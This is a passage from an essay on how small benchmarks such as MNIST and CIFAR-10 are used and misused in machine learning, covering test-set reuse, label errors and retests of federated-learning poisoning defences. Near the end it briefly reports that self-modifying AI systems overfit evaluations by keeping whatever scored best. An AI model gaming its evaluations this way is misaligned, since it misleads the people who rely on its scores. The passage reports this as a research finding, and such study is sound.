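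When everyone reports results on the same dataset, it is also harder for researchers to choose one that makes their method look good. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that researchers can pick favourable benchmarks when several coexist, but they also present the argument that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already fit its quirks.

Reviewers can pressure researchers into using standard datasets. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that almost every researcher is eventually told that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset", and so learns to choose safe datasets. As an example, it looked at papers with more than 500 citations on improving language models, and all of them had used GLUE, a collection of language tests.

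This fits their account but does not prove it, because authors may have wanted the comparison anyway, and nobody there counted reviews. Reviewers can also have the opposite effect, since a reviewer who asks for ImageNet results makes an MNIST-only paper harder to publish. Pressure from reviewers probably explains why so many papers include CIFAR-10 better than it explains why some use it alone.

Researchers often pick up the habit as students. In the CIFAR survey, 65% of respondents had first encountered the dataset as students, and most of those in academia used it in their own teaching. This is a sensible use, and *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) lists education among the purposes of benchmark datasets, along with quick checks of new methods. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), discussing an older set of standard datasets, the archive at the University of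 California, Irvine, argued that concentrating on ready-made data left young researchers unprepared to turn a new problem into something a program could learn. The evidence was informal conversation with colleagues, but the worry is reasonable, because someone who has only downloaded CIFAR-10 has never had to decide what the classes should be.

### The trouble with other data

Other datasets take more work to use, even when they are public. Romano and colleagues, who maintain a free collection of datasets, write in *PMLB v1.0* (2020) that public benchmark datasets are plentiful but often hard to access, awkward to combine and full of quality problems. They had an interest in saying so, since their collection is meant to fix these problems. Still, a dataset that loads with a single command is appealing to anyone who would otherwise have to clean and reformat one before the first experiment.

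To share private data, a hospital would presumably have to remove patients' names, agree on terms and perhaps pay doctors to label images. Federated learning is meant for such records, so its researchers have particular difficulty getting suitable data. Direct evidence of how often confidentiality decides the choice of dataset is hard to find. Confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation, because vision researchers often borrow well-known datasets from other tasks even when public ones made for their own exist.

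### What the citation models found

Souza and colleagues also asked whether papers that use CIFAR-10 have more influence, measured by citations in patents and in other papers. They counted a dataset as used if a paper's title, abstract or keywords mentioned it. In simplified form, their model is

$$E[\text{citations}] = \exp(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 D + \text{other terms})$$

where $C$ is 1 if the paper mentions only CIFAR-10, and $D$ is 1 if it mentions CIFAR-10 along with other datasets. The other terms adjust for the year, the field, the numbers of authors, references and datasets, and the share of authors from companies, among other things. A coefficient $\beta$ corresponds to a proportional difference of $e^{\beta} - 1$. For patents, $\beta_1$ was 0.418, or 52% more citations than similar papers that did not mention CIFAR-10.

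| Papers that mention | Cited by | 2010–2022 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only CIFAR-10 | Patents | 52% more | 100% more | 44% more (weak evidence) |
| CIFAR-10 and others | Patents | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Only CIFAR-10 | Papers | No clear difference | 64% more | No clear difference |
| CIFAR-10 and others | Papers | No clear difference | 182% more | 29% fewer |

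CIFAR-10 papers were popular with scientists at first, but became less so later. When the model also included ImageNet, papers mentioning ImageNet had 47% more scientific citations over the whole period. Souza and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 has stayed useful in industry, where speed and cost can matter more than a scientific advance.

The patent advantage is small in absolute terms and uncertain. The average paper had only about 0.16 patent citations, so 52% more means roughly eight extra citations per hundred papers, and the margin of error runs from about 9% to 110%. When the researchers grouped all CIFAR-10 papers together, whether or not the papers mentioned other datasets, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that small datasets play a special part when used alone, but it also means that the finding depends on how one groups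 the papers.

Souza and colleagues call the study mainly descriptive and do not claim to show cause and effect. CIFAR-10 may simply be common in topics that interest companies, such as fitting networks onto small chips. A paper that mentions only CIFAR-10 in its abstract may also report results on other datasets, so these figures do not isolate papers that tested only on CIFAR-10. The models also exclude the 23 most-cited papers, including the one that introduced ResNet, because those papers were too far from the average.

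The models have two larger gaps as a guide to a dataset's worth. A citation shows that someone thought a paper worth mentioning, not whether the method worked on that person's data. The models also leave out what researchers did before publication. If a team tried twenty ideas on CIFAR-10, dropped nineteen and published the last with ImageNet results, its paper would count as an ImageNet paper, even though the team had used CIFAR-10 to choose the idea.

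### The case for small datasets

Greydanus compares MNIST to the fruit fly. Fruit flies breed in days and cost almost nothing to feed, and geneticists used what they learned from them about heredity to guide the far more expensive study of human genes. Several standard deep learning techniques likewise began as MNIST experiments. Bengio and Fergus credit CIFAR-10 with a similar role in the development of AlexNet, whose 2012 ImageNet win made deep learning dominant, though Souza and colleagues could not interview AlexNet's creators.

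Cheap experiments let people without much money take part in the field. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. Academics have often contributed ideas that others later scaled up. If only large experiments counted as evidence, most universities could not take part.

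Small datasets also let researchers repeat an experiment many times. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. If the scores of two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the difference between single runs has a standard error of about 0.42 points, which would hide a real advantage of 0.2. With 25 runs each, the standard error falls to about 0.08 and the advantage would usually show. At Jordan's speed, all 50 runs would take under three minutes. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that many influential studies of large language models rest on a single run, which other groups can seldom afford to repeat.

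Small datasets also save time on ideas that do not work. If a large test takes 100 hours and a small one takes an hour, testing 100 ideas at full scale takes 10,000 hours. If small tests first rule out 60 of them, the total falls to 4,100 hours, including the small tests. Many failures are programming errors, which show up on MNIST as readily as on larger datasets.

Small datasets can also help to explain results. A "lottery ticket" is a sparse part of a large network that can be trained on its own to the same accuracy. Greydanus spent two days studying such tickets on MNIST-1D, an artificial dataset in which each digit is a line of 40 numbers. Reversing every line left the ticket's advantage intact, but scrambling the order of the numbers reduced it considerably, so part of the advantage came from the relationship between neighbouring numbers.

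### A first test or the only test

These arguments support starting with a small dataset. Greydanus writes that small-scale research should always be done with scaling up in mind, and two of his results show why. He let a program design an activation function, the formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. It clearly beat the usual choices on MNIST-1D but was only average on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He also found that pooling, a way of summarising neighbouring values, helped when training examples were few but made little difference or did harm when they were plentiful. Researchers who rely on a small test can therefore reject a method that would have been useful with more data, or accept one that would not have been.

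Limited computing power is a poor reason to test on only one dataset, because a second small one adds little computation. A group that can't train on ImageNet can still use sensor readings or a table of loan applications. Comparison with earlier methods is a good reason to include CIFAR-10 in a paper, but the results show only how methods compare on CIFAR-10. Researchers who must keep records confidential are justified in using a public substitute, preferably one of the more realistic ones, such as FEMNIST in federated learning. Reviewers' expectations and habits from university explain why researchers choose a dataset but don't justify the choice, since neither depends on what the method is for.

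A single standard dataset can be enough when the claim is equally narrow. Jordan's record is for how fast a network can learn CIFAR-10, so it can only be tested on CIFAR-10. One clear failure on MNIST can refute a claim that some effect occurs in every network. A mathematical proof may need only an illustration, and a cheque-reading program may process data very like MNIST. The claim that a new defence protects models shared by hospitals or banks is much wider, and handwritten digits are not sufficient evidence for it, even if researchers are short of GPUs.

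## Has repeated use made the test sets unreliable?

A test score is fair only if the test images played no part in building the classifier. MNIST and CIFAR-10 stopped meeting this condition long ago, because researchers see which designs scored well on the test images, build on those designs and test the results on the same images. After thousands of papers, classifiers may do better on each dataset's 10,000 test images than on digits or photographs in general. That would be a failure of internal validity, which researchers can look for by collecting new test images.

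### How a test set could wear out

Suppose 1,000 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 95%. On a test set of 10,000 images, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points, and the highest score would be about 95.7%. Reporting only that score would suggest an improvement that did not exist. On 10,000 new images from the same source, the same classifier would most likely score about 95%.

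Reusing a test set can do more damage when earlier scores guide the design of the next classifier. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the largest error among $k$ scores on $n$ images as of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the classifiers are chosen without looking at the test results, but it can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each choice depends on earlier scores. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 images, ignoring constants, that is about 3 percentage points against 32. Someone could get near the higher figure by creating many classifiers that guess at random, keeping those that score above chance and combining their votes. The combined classifier would score above chance on this test set but would do no better than guessing on any other.

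A fresh test set built by the same recipe should expose such a classifier, but the new images may also happen to be harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore split the change in a classifier's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{reuse}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

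Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates over all the images that the old and new procedures could supply. To separate the effect of reuse from that of a difference in difficulty, researchers need many classifiers from different years rather than a single one, because the later classifiers are the product of more tuning on the old test set. If reuse is to blame, their improvement over earlier classifiers should be smaller on the new images than on the old ones.

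### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues began by building a new test set for CIFAR-10, described in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search keyword in the 80 Million Tiny Images collection and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class ("stealth bomber" was the most common for airplanes). One researcher followed the original labelling instructions to pick about 9,000 unused images from the same collection, and a second removed the unclear ones. From the rest, the team drew about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier until the set was complete, so existing classifiers could not influence which images they chose.

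Every classifier did worse on the new images. In the 2019 results, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. The best network went from 98.4% to 95.5%, typical ResNet and VGG networks from about 93% to 85%, and the weakest methods from the low 80s to about 70%. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

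By this formula, a network that classifies 93% of the old images correctly scores about 84.5% on the new ones, and a network that scores 98% on the old images scores about 92.9%. The gap between them grows from 5 points to more than 8, whereas overfitting to the old test set should have shrunk it.

The strongest networks look slightly better when their decline on the new images is measured in percentage points of accuracy rather than as a relative increase in mistakes. Some of them made three times as many mistakes on the new images as on the old, while simpler networks such as VGG, ResNet and AlexNet made roughly twice as many. Whether the better networks held up better therefore depends on the measure used. Both measures give the same ranking, which changed little on the new images. Among the 30 classifiers in the 2018 study, the leader stayed first, none moved more than four places, and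 most moves were between networks less than a percentage point apart on the old test set.

Recht and colleagues also retrained three networks on reshuffled versions of the original CIFAR-10, then tested them on images that had previously been training images. Accuracy was slightly higher than the official scores. It should have fallen if the designs had suited only the official test images. Reuse is therefore an unlikely cause of the large drop, and the best remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. It is unclear why they were harder, since people recognised them without much trouble.

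For ImageNet, the team collected 10,000 new photographs, ten for each of the 1,000 classes, from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals. Accuracy on these was 11 to 14 points lower, and the best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The networks' ranking again changed little.

The method of choosing photographs strongly affected measured accuracy. As in the original project, paid online workers had marked which photographs showed the relevant class. The team made three correctly labelled test sets from the same candidate photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set for the version meant to match the original's approval rates, 3.2 points lower for the version limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had approved, and 2.1 points higher for the version made up of the most widely approved photographs.

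*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching was flawed. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its approval rate depended partly on chance. The Flickr candidates included many mediocre pictures, while the makers of ImageNet had already filtered out most of theirs. A Flickr picture with eight approvals out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same count to be a mediocre one that had scored well by chance. When 40 workers judged each picture, average approval was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured.

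After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop. Overfitting may explain some of the rest, or the two test sets may differ in other ways. Repeated use could also have inflated every score by a similar amount without changing the models' ranking, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. To check for that, they would have needed images from the original sample that the dataset's creators had set aside.

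### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST's creators never distributed 50,000 of its test digits. Yadav and Bottou had the original scans but only a two-paragraph description of how the creators had processed them. They wrote a program from the description, matched its output to the 60,000 known training digits, corrected the program after studying the worst matches, and repeated these steps. Apart from a one-pixel shift in about 0.25% of the images, no pixel in the final version's output was off by more than 3 brightness levels out of 255. They then used the program to recreate the missing test digits.

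LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the reconstructed copies of the same digits, so the reconstruction made no real difference. It misclassified 1.08% of the 50,000 lost digits, and other methods also did slightly worse on them.

| Method, trained on MNIST | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
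| Vote of the three most similar training digits | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 change places in the ranking, and they are too close to tell apart on either test set. The error rates rose by about a tenth to two fifths. Yadav and Bottou attribute the rise to repeated use, but reuse may not explain all of it. The three-nearest-neighbour classifier has almost nothing to tune, and its error rose too, though by less than the margin of error. Another possible cause is that the 48 census workers who wrote half of the official test digits had neater handwriting than their colleagues.

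### Why the ranking survives

Two classifiers that face the same images share the same luck. If a test set happens to contain many badly written sevens, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. Only the images on which the classifiers disagree affect the comparison. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of images that only the first classifier gets wrong, and $n_{21}$ the number that only the second gets wrong. Yadav and Bottou give this condition for concluding, with 95% confidence, that the first is worse:

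$$n_{12} - n_{21} \geq 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

In one example, the first classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images and the second makes 170. The first alone misclassifies 40 images and the second alone misclassifies 10. The difference of 30 is well above the 12 needed to conclude that the second is better. That conclusion would hold even if this were one of up to 4,545 comparisons and the threshold were made stricter to allow for them. The error rates themselves become unreliable much sooner. After 50 experiments, the margin around the first classifier's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish it from 1.7%.

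Comparing two classifiers on the same test images works better the more alike the classifiers are, and in practice they are very alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that an average pair was right or wrong together on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A high score is therefore much less likely to arise by luck among a thousand similar networks than among a thousand unrelated ones.

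In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly measured the effect of such tuning by training 36,000 models on five datasets, including CIFAR-10. In each round they trained 30 versions of a network with random settings, such as the size of the training steps. They picked the best version twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set. Picking by test score raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the ordinary variation between rounds, and did not change the ranking of the eight networks tested.

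Tuning on the test set distorts rankings more when it is done for only one network than when it is done for all of them. Across the five datasets, 18 of the 40 networks could overtake a rival if they alone were tuned this way. When every network was, only two neighbouring pairs changed places, and the differences within those pairs could easily be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence on its own, because the eight networks' scores were so far apart that only one network could change places even when it alone was tuned on the test set. Trying thirty random settings is also a much milder form of reuse than a decade of researchers learning from each other's scores.

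Competitions provide evidence from real use. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred Kaggle contests. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against a public ranking, but a separate test set, used once, decided the winner. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public ranking predicted the final one remarkably well, though its authors had expected overfitting to be a bigger problem.

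*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) acknowledges that many later studies have found stable model rankings, but adds that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Many of today's top CIFAR-10 scores come from networks pretrained on different data, so the older results may not apply to them. *HARENA* (2026) reports no known comparable check of the test sets used in activity recognition from wearable sensors.

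Benchmarks that report many scores may also be easier to overfit. One explanation for the good results so far is that researchers mostly respond to clear new records, so they learn little else about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when entries can be best in many different ways. They simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker could see every entry that no earlier entry beat on all tasks, the attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the attacker could see only new overall records. They do not establish how often this happens in honest research. CIFAR-10 is probably less vulnerable because papers that use it mostly compare a single accuracy figure.

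Automated research could be a greater threat, since a program can consult a test set far more often than a person would. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports experiments in which some systems overfit after repeatedly modifying themselves and keeping whatever scored best. Even with 10,000 evaluation examples, one system adopted 71 changes that were not real improvements.

### Wrong labels in the test sets

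A test set can also be unreliable from the start because some of its labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for such errors. For each image, a network that had not been trained on that image's label estimated the probability of every class. The researchers used these estimates to calculate roughly how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that many images, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeded that of the official label. Five online workers reviewed each flagged image, and the researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

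| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of test set | Workers agreed on another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

The rates are lower limits because nobody checked the unflagged images in most of the datasets. For ImageNet, experts reviewed a sample and found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, which puts the total near 20%. In more than half of those cases, the picture showed both the official class and another, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong.

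Even MNIST's few label errors matter for the most accurate models. The best committee of networks described earlier made only nine mistakes, so its answers must have matched the official label on at least one of the ten digits that the workers would have relabelled. Further gains in the official score could come from learning the annotators' mistakes.

Correcting the labels left the rankings of 34 ImageNet networks and 13 CIFAR-10 networks largely unchanged. The ImageNet ranking changed much more when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at images with a clear corrected label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first of the 34 by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks are better at picking up labellers' systematic mistakes.

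A smaller network can therefore overtake a larger one if enough of the test images are mislabelled. Suppose that, judged by the corrected labels, the larger network is $d$ points better on correctly labelled images and the smaller one is $e$ points better on mislabelled images. The smaller network is better overall once the mislabelled share exceeds $d/(d+e)$, which is 10% when $d = 2$ and $e = 18$. Northcutt and colleagues simulated higher shares by removing correctly labelled images at random. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 when the share rose by 5 percentage points. The official scores would have hidden both reversals, because they count a prediction that matches a wrong label as correct.

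These thresholds are uncertain. The CIFAR-10 result depends on only 18 images. On ImageNet, the researchers used a ResNet-50 to flag the errors and counted an image as correctable only if workers agreed with that network's suggestion. This probably favours networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 rose to second place. The simulation also assumes that noisier datasets contain the same sorts of mistakes. Errors in training labels are a separate problem, because they affect what a network learns.

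Recent work suggests that wrong labels do the most harm in test sets built to be difficult, because collecting the images that classifiers get wrong also collects images with wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that error rates in test sets derived from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than in ImageNet itself. On one collection of hard images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that about half of the best model's apparent mistakes were on images whose accepted labels were all wrong. Accepting additional correct labels raised the model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when the researchers also stopped accepting wrong labels, which had given the model undeserved credit, its score on images for which a correct class existed rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%.

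Correcting labels can overturn a ranking. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked a benchmark for detecting whether a given object appears in a picture. Some models near the top dropped to the bottom under the corrected labels. The errors were unevenly split between "yes" and "no" answers, so they hurt some models' scores more than others'. Rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are stable, but those on a test set with more errors, or more unevenly split ones, may not be.

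### Why new test images do not settle the question of realism

Fears that repeated use had made the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets unreliable were mostly exaggerated. Scores are somewhat too high, and tiny differences between leading methods mean little, but a method that clearly beats another on the old test images usually also beats it on new images of the same kind.

The experiments needed new images of the same kind as the originals. Recht and colleagues drew on the same collection of tiny photographs with the same keywords, and Yadav and Bottou gave the lost digits the same size and centring as the old ones. A method that works only on centred digits would therefore pass the MNIST check but fail on forms where people write outside the boxes. Correcting the labels does not help with this either, because it does not make the test images any more like hospital scans.

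The CIFAR-10 experiment gives some reason to worry about using classifiers in practice. The researchers tried hard to reproduce the original data, but small differences they could not identify still lowered some classifiers' accuracy by 15 percentage points. New cameras, different hospitals or rarer classes would change the data far more. Yadav and Bottou likewise concluded that a change in the data is much more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set.

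## How can an easy dataset make a weak method look strong?

A test set with correct labels and fresh images can still be a poor test if it is too easy. Scores may be too close to 100% to tell methods apart, which is called the ceiling effect. An easy test may also contain none of the damage that a method is meant to prevent.

### Scores close to the maximum

Suppose one method classifies 99.5% of MNIST's 10,000 test digits correctly and another 99.6%. They make 50 and 40 mistakes, so the whole difference is ten digits. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

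$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times (0.005 \times 0.995 + 0.004 \times 0.996)} \approx 9.5$$

digits. The gap is therefore about one standard error, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much nearly 30% of the time.

The better score may still reflect a real improvement, since it means a fifth fewer mistakes. On a harder dataset, where the weaker method scored 90%, the same reduction would cut mistakes from 1,000 to 800. That gap is about five standard errors and would almost never arise by chance. For the MNIST gap to reach even two standard errors, the test set would need about 36,000 digits, fewer than the 60,000 test digits that MNIST's creators originally prepared.

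Testing both methods on the same digits allows a sharper comparison, because Yadav and Bottou's rule counts only the digits that exactly one method gets wrong. Suppose the weaker method makes 50 mistakes and the stronger one makes 40. If they share 35 mistakes, the weaker one alone misclassifies 15 digits and the stronger one alone misclassifies 5. The difference of 10 exceeds the 7.6 that the rule requires for 95% confidence. If they share only 10 mistakes, the counts are 40 and 30, and the same difference could easily be luck because the rule now requires 14.2. The difference is large enough only if the methods share at least 28 mistakes. Readers can't work out the number of shared mistakes from two accuracy figures, so a paper that reports such a small gap should also report how many digits only one method gets wrong.

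Even a clear paired result compares two trained networks rather than two methods. Either method might make ten more mistakes after another training run. MNIST's test set also has at least 15 wrong labels, which could account for part of a ten-mistake gap.

The ceiling effect mostly helps weak methods, because a strong method has almost no room to show its advantage and a weak one can score within half a point of the best published result.

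### When nothing goes wrong anyway

Suppose a defence keeps a model's accuracy at 98% during an attack. The defence has helped if accuracy would otherwise have fallen to 10%, but not if it would have stayed at 98%. Khan and colleagues, who found MNIST in most of the papers they surveyed on defences for federated learning, argue that on a simple dataset nobody can tell which is the case. They list the use of such datasets among six common faults in how researchers test these defences.

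They retested three defences that work at different stages of training. In the main experiments, 20% of the participants were dishonest and tried to lower the shared model's accuracy on all inputs. The attackers knew how the server combined updates and could usually see the honest participants' updates, which helped them do harm without making their own updates look extreme.

Under Trimmed Mean, a rule for combining updates, the server sorts the changes participants propose for each model weight, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. The attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by more on the other datasets, with a peak of 50 points on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues conclude that Trimmed Mean is robust only on MNIST. However, their figures vary within the paper. Elsewhere they report a two-point drop on MNIST, from 98% to 96%, and a 28-point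 drop on CIFAR-10 with a different network, from 71% to 43%.

FLDetector tries to identify and remove dishonest participants. The server predicts each participant's next update from the previous one and from how the shared model has changed since. It measures how far the real update is from the prediction and averages this distance over recent rounds. If the averages fall into distinct clusters, the server removes the participants with larger averages and restarts training. To make the task harder, Khan and colleagues slightly altered the images or the labels. FLDetector made no errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but it missed every dishonest participant on FEMNIST.

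FedRecover repairs a model after an attack without making the honest participants repeat all their work, as retraining from scratch would. Once the server has identified the dishonest participants, it estimates most of the others' updates from records of the original training. It requests real updates only in the opening and closing rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is abnormally large. *FedRecover* (2022), which introduced the method, tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, shopping records and phone sensor readings, but showed most of its results only for MNIST.

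In the retest, accuracy on MNIST was 92% before the attack, 80% after it and 91% after recovery. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the recovered models remained 11 and 19 points short, even though participants in the CIFAR-10 test sent real updates every five rounds instead of every ten. FedRecover fell short on these two datasets even when there had been no attack, so at least part of the shortfall must come from poor estimates.

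### Are the images the reason?

Khan and colleagues attribute these results mainly to how far apart honest updates are. They argue that honest participants send similar updates on easy data, so a harmful one stands out, but that honest updates vary more on harder data, so a harmful one can go unnoticed. They add that more scattered updates are also harder for FedRecover to estimate.

A small example shows why the spread of honest proposals matters for Trimmed Mean. Suppose eight honest participants propose changes to one weight of 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and so on up to 1.07, which average 1. Two dishonest participants propose very low values. The server discards the two lowest values, which are the dishonest ones, and the two highest, which are honest. The remaining six average 0.98, so the attack has little effect. Now suppose the honest proposals run from −2.5 to 4.5 in steps of 1. They still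 average 1, and the server again discards both dishonest values along with the two highest honest ones, but the remaining six average 0, so the weight does not change.

The explanation is plausible, but updates can be far apart for reasons that have little to do with difficult images. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data affects federated learning, distinguishes noise within each participant's training from differences between participants. Noise increases when there are more classes, when images within a class vary more, or when classes look alike. Participants differ when, for example, they have different handwriting or hold different mixes of classes.

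FEMNIST differs from MNIST in having 62 classes and real writers. Nguyen and colleagues rate both FEMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as medium for variety within classes and for separation between classes. If those ratings are right, neither trait explains why FLDetector worked perfectly on Fashion-MNIST but was useless on FEMNIST.

FEMNIST alone does not explain the failure either. *FLDetector* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that it caught all the dishonest participants among 300 FEMNIST writers, under four attacks and four rules for combining updates. It did slightly worse on MNIST, where it missed up to 11% of them. (One MNIST entry says it missed all of them but classified 97% of participants correctly, which is impossible when 28% are dishonest and must be a misprint.) Khan and colleagues relied on these results for unaltered data and did not run unaltered FEMNIST in their own set-up,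 so it is unclear whether their small alterations or some other difference between the experiments caused the total failure.

The rest of the set-up can greatly affect results even when the images stay the same. Khan and colleagues tested Trimmed Mean on Fashion-MNIST, dividing the images among participants in two ways, each at several degrees of unevenness. With the most even division, the attack lowered accuracy by 5 points, from 89% to 84%. With the most uneven, it lowered accuracy by 27 points, from 86% to 59%. This supports the idea that attackers benefit when honest participants differ, but it is not evidence about easy and hard images.

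The training algorithm also affects how much damage an attack does. In FedSGD, each participant sends a correction based on one small batch of its data every round. In FedAvg, participants train on all their data before sending anything, so the model needs far fewer rounds. The attack on MNIST lowered accuracy by at most two points with FedAvg, but by 12 points in the FedRecover test, which used FedSGD. Khan and colleagues suggest that slower training gives attackers more time to do damage.

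In that test, they used FedSGD for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but FedAvg for FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, so the test does not isolate the effect of dataset difficulty. But they also found that FedAvg makes recovery easier, and FedRecover still did worse on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the two harder datasets. This strengthens the case that FedRecover struggles with difficult data.

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are easier to compare, because each has ten equal or nearly equal classes and researchers divide all three artificially. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) retested FLDetector on all three, dividing each in the same way among 100 participants, 20 of them dishonest. *SoK* (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares some of their results with similar ones from *FLDetector* and Khan and colleagues. Higher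 figures are worse for the defence.

| Source | Defence and attack | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Trimmed Mean with FedSGD, general disruption | Points of accuracy lost | 12 | 11 | – |
| *FLDetector* | Median of the updates, general disruption | Points of accuracy lost | 28 | – | 38 |
| *SoK* | Average over defences, general disruption | Points of accuracy lost | 34 | – | 21 |
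| *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* | FLDetector, one backdoor attack | Dishonest participants missed | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* | FLDetector, another backdoor attack | Dishonest participants missed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Khan and colleagues | FLDetector with FedAvg, attack tailored to it | Dishonest participants missed | 100% | 100% | 67% |

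Among the five rows with figures for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the defence did better on MNIST in two, worse in two and equally badly in one. The 5% and 85% figures fit the explanation about difficulty very well, but the tailored attack, designed with knowledge of how FLDetector works, was more successful on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

In *SoK*, accuracy fell more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 under seven of the eight attacks that tamper directly with updates. Part of the reason is that accuracy without an attack was higher on MNIST (95%) than on CIFAR-10 (71%), while random guessing would score about 10% on either. Under the attack in the table, accuracy lost 40% of its margin over guessing on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10, so the higher starting accuracy explains much of the difference but not all of it.

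All the CIFAR-10 results also come from larger networks than the MNIST ones, so none of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the images. Comparing MNIST with Fashion-MNIST comes closer, because each of the two sources that tested both datasets used the same network design for both. Their figures are mostly similar. For instance, the 5% and 10% represent one and two missed participants out of 20.

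Khan and colleagues therefore go too far in calling MNIST "intrinsically robust". Defences can do well on it when training is fast, participants are alike and the attack is not tailored to the defence, but they can do very badly when these conditions change. The practical warning still holds, because a good result on MNIST may not carry over to other data, or even to another experiment on MNIST.

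### The same test without the defence

Researchers can find out whether a test is too easy by running it again without the defence. Let $a_c$ be the accuracy without an attack, $a_u$ the accuracy under attack with no defence, and $a_d$ the accuracy under attack with the defence. The share of the damage that the defence prevents is

$$\frac{a_d - a_u}{a_c - a_u}$$

If the attack does no damage to an undefended model, the denominator is zero and the test cannot show that the defence works, however high $a_d$ is. The attackers should be free to adapt their attack to the undefended model, since an attack designed to evade Trimmed Mean may not be the most harmful one against a server that averages all updates.

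The Trimmed Mean retest by Khan and colleagues compares training with and without the attack, using Trimmed Mean both times. The small loss on MNIST could therefore mean either that the defence worked or that the attack was harmless.

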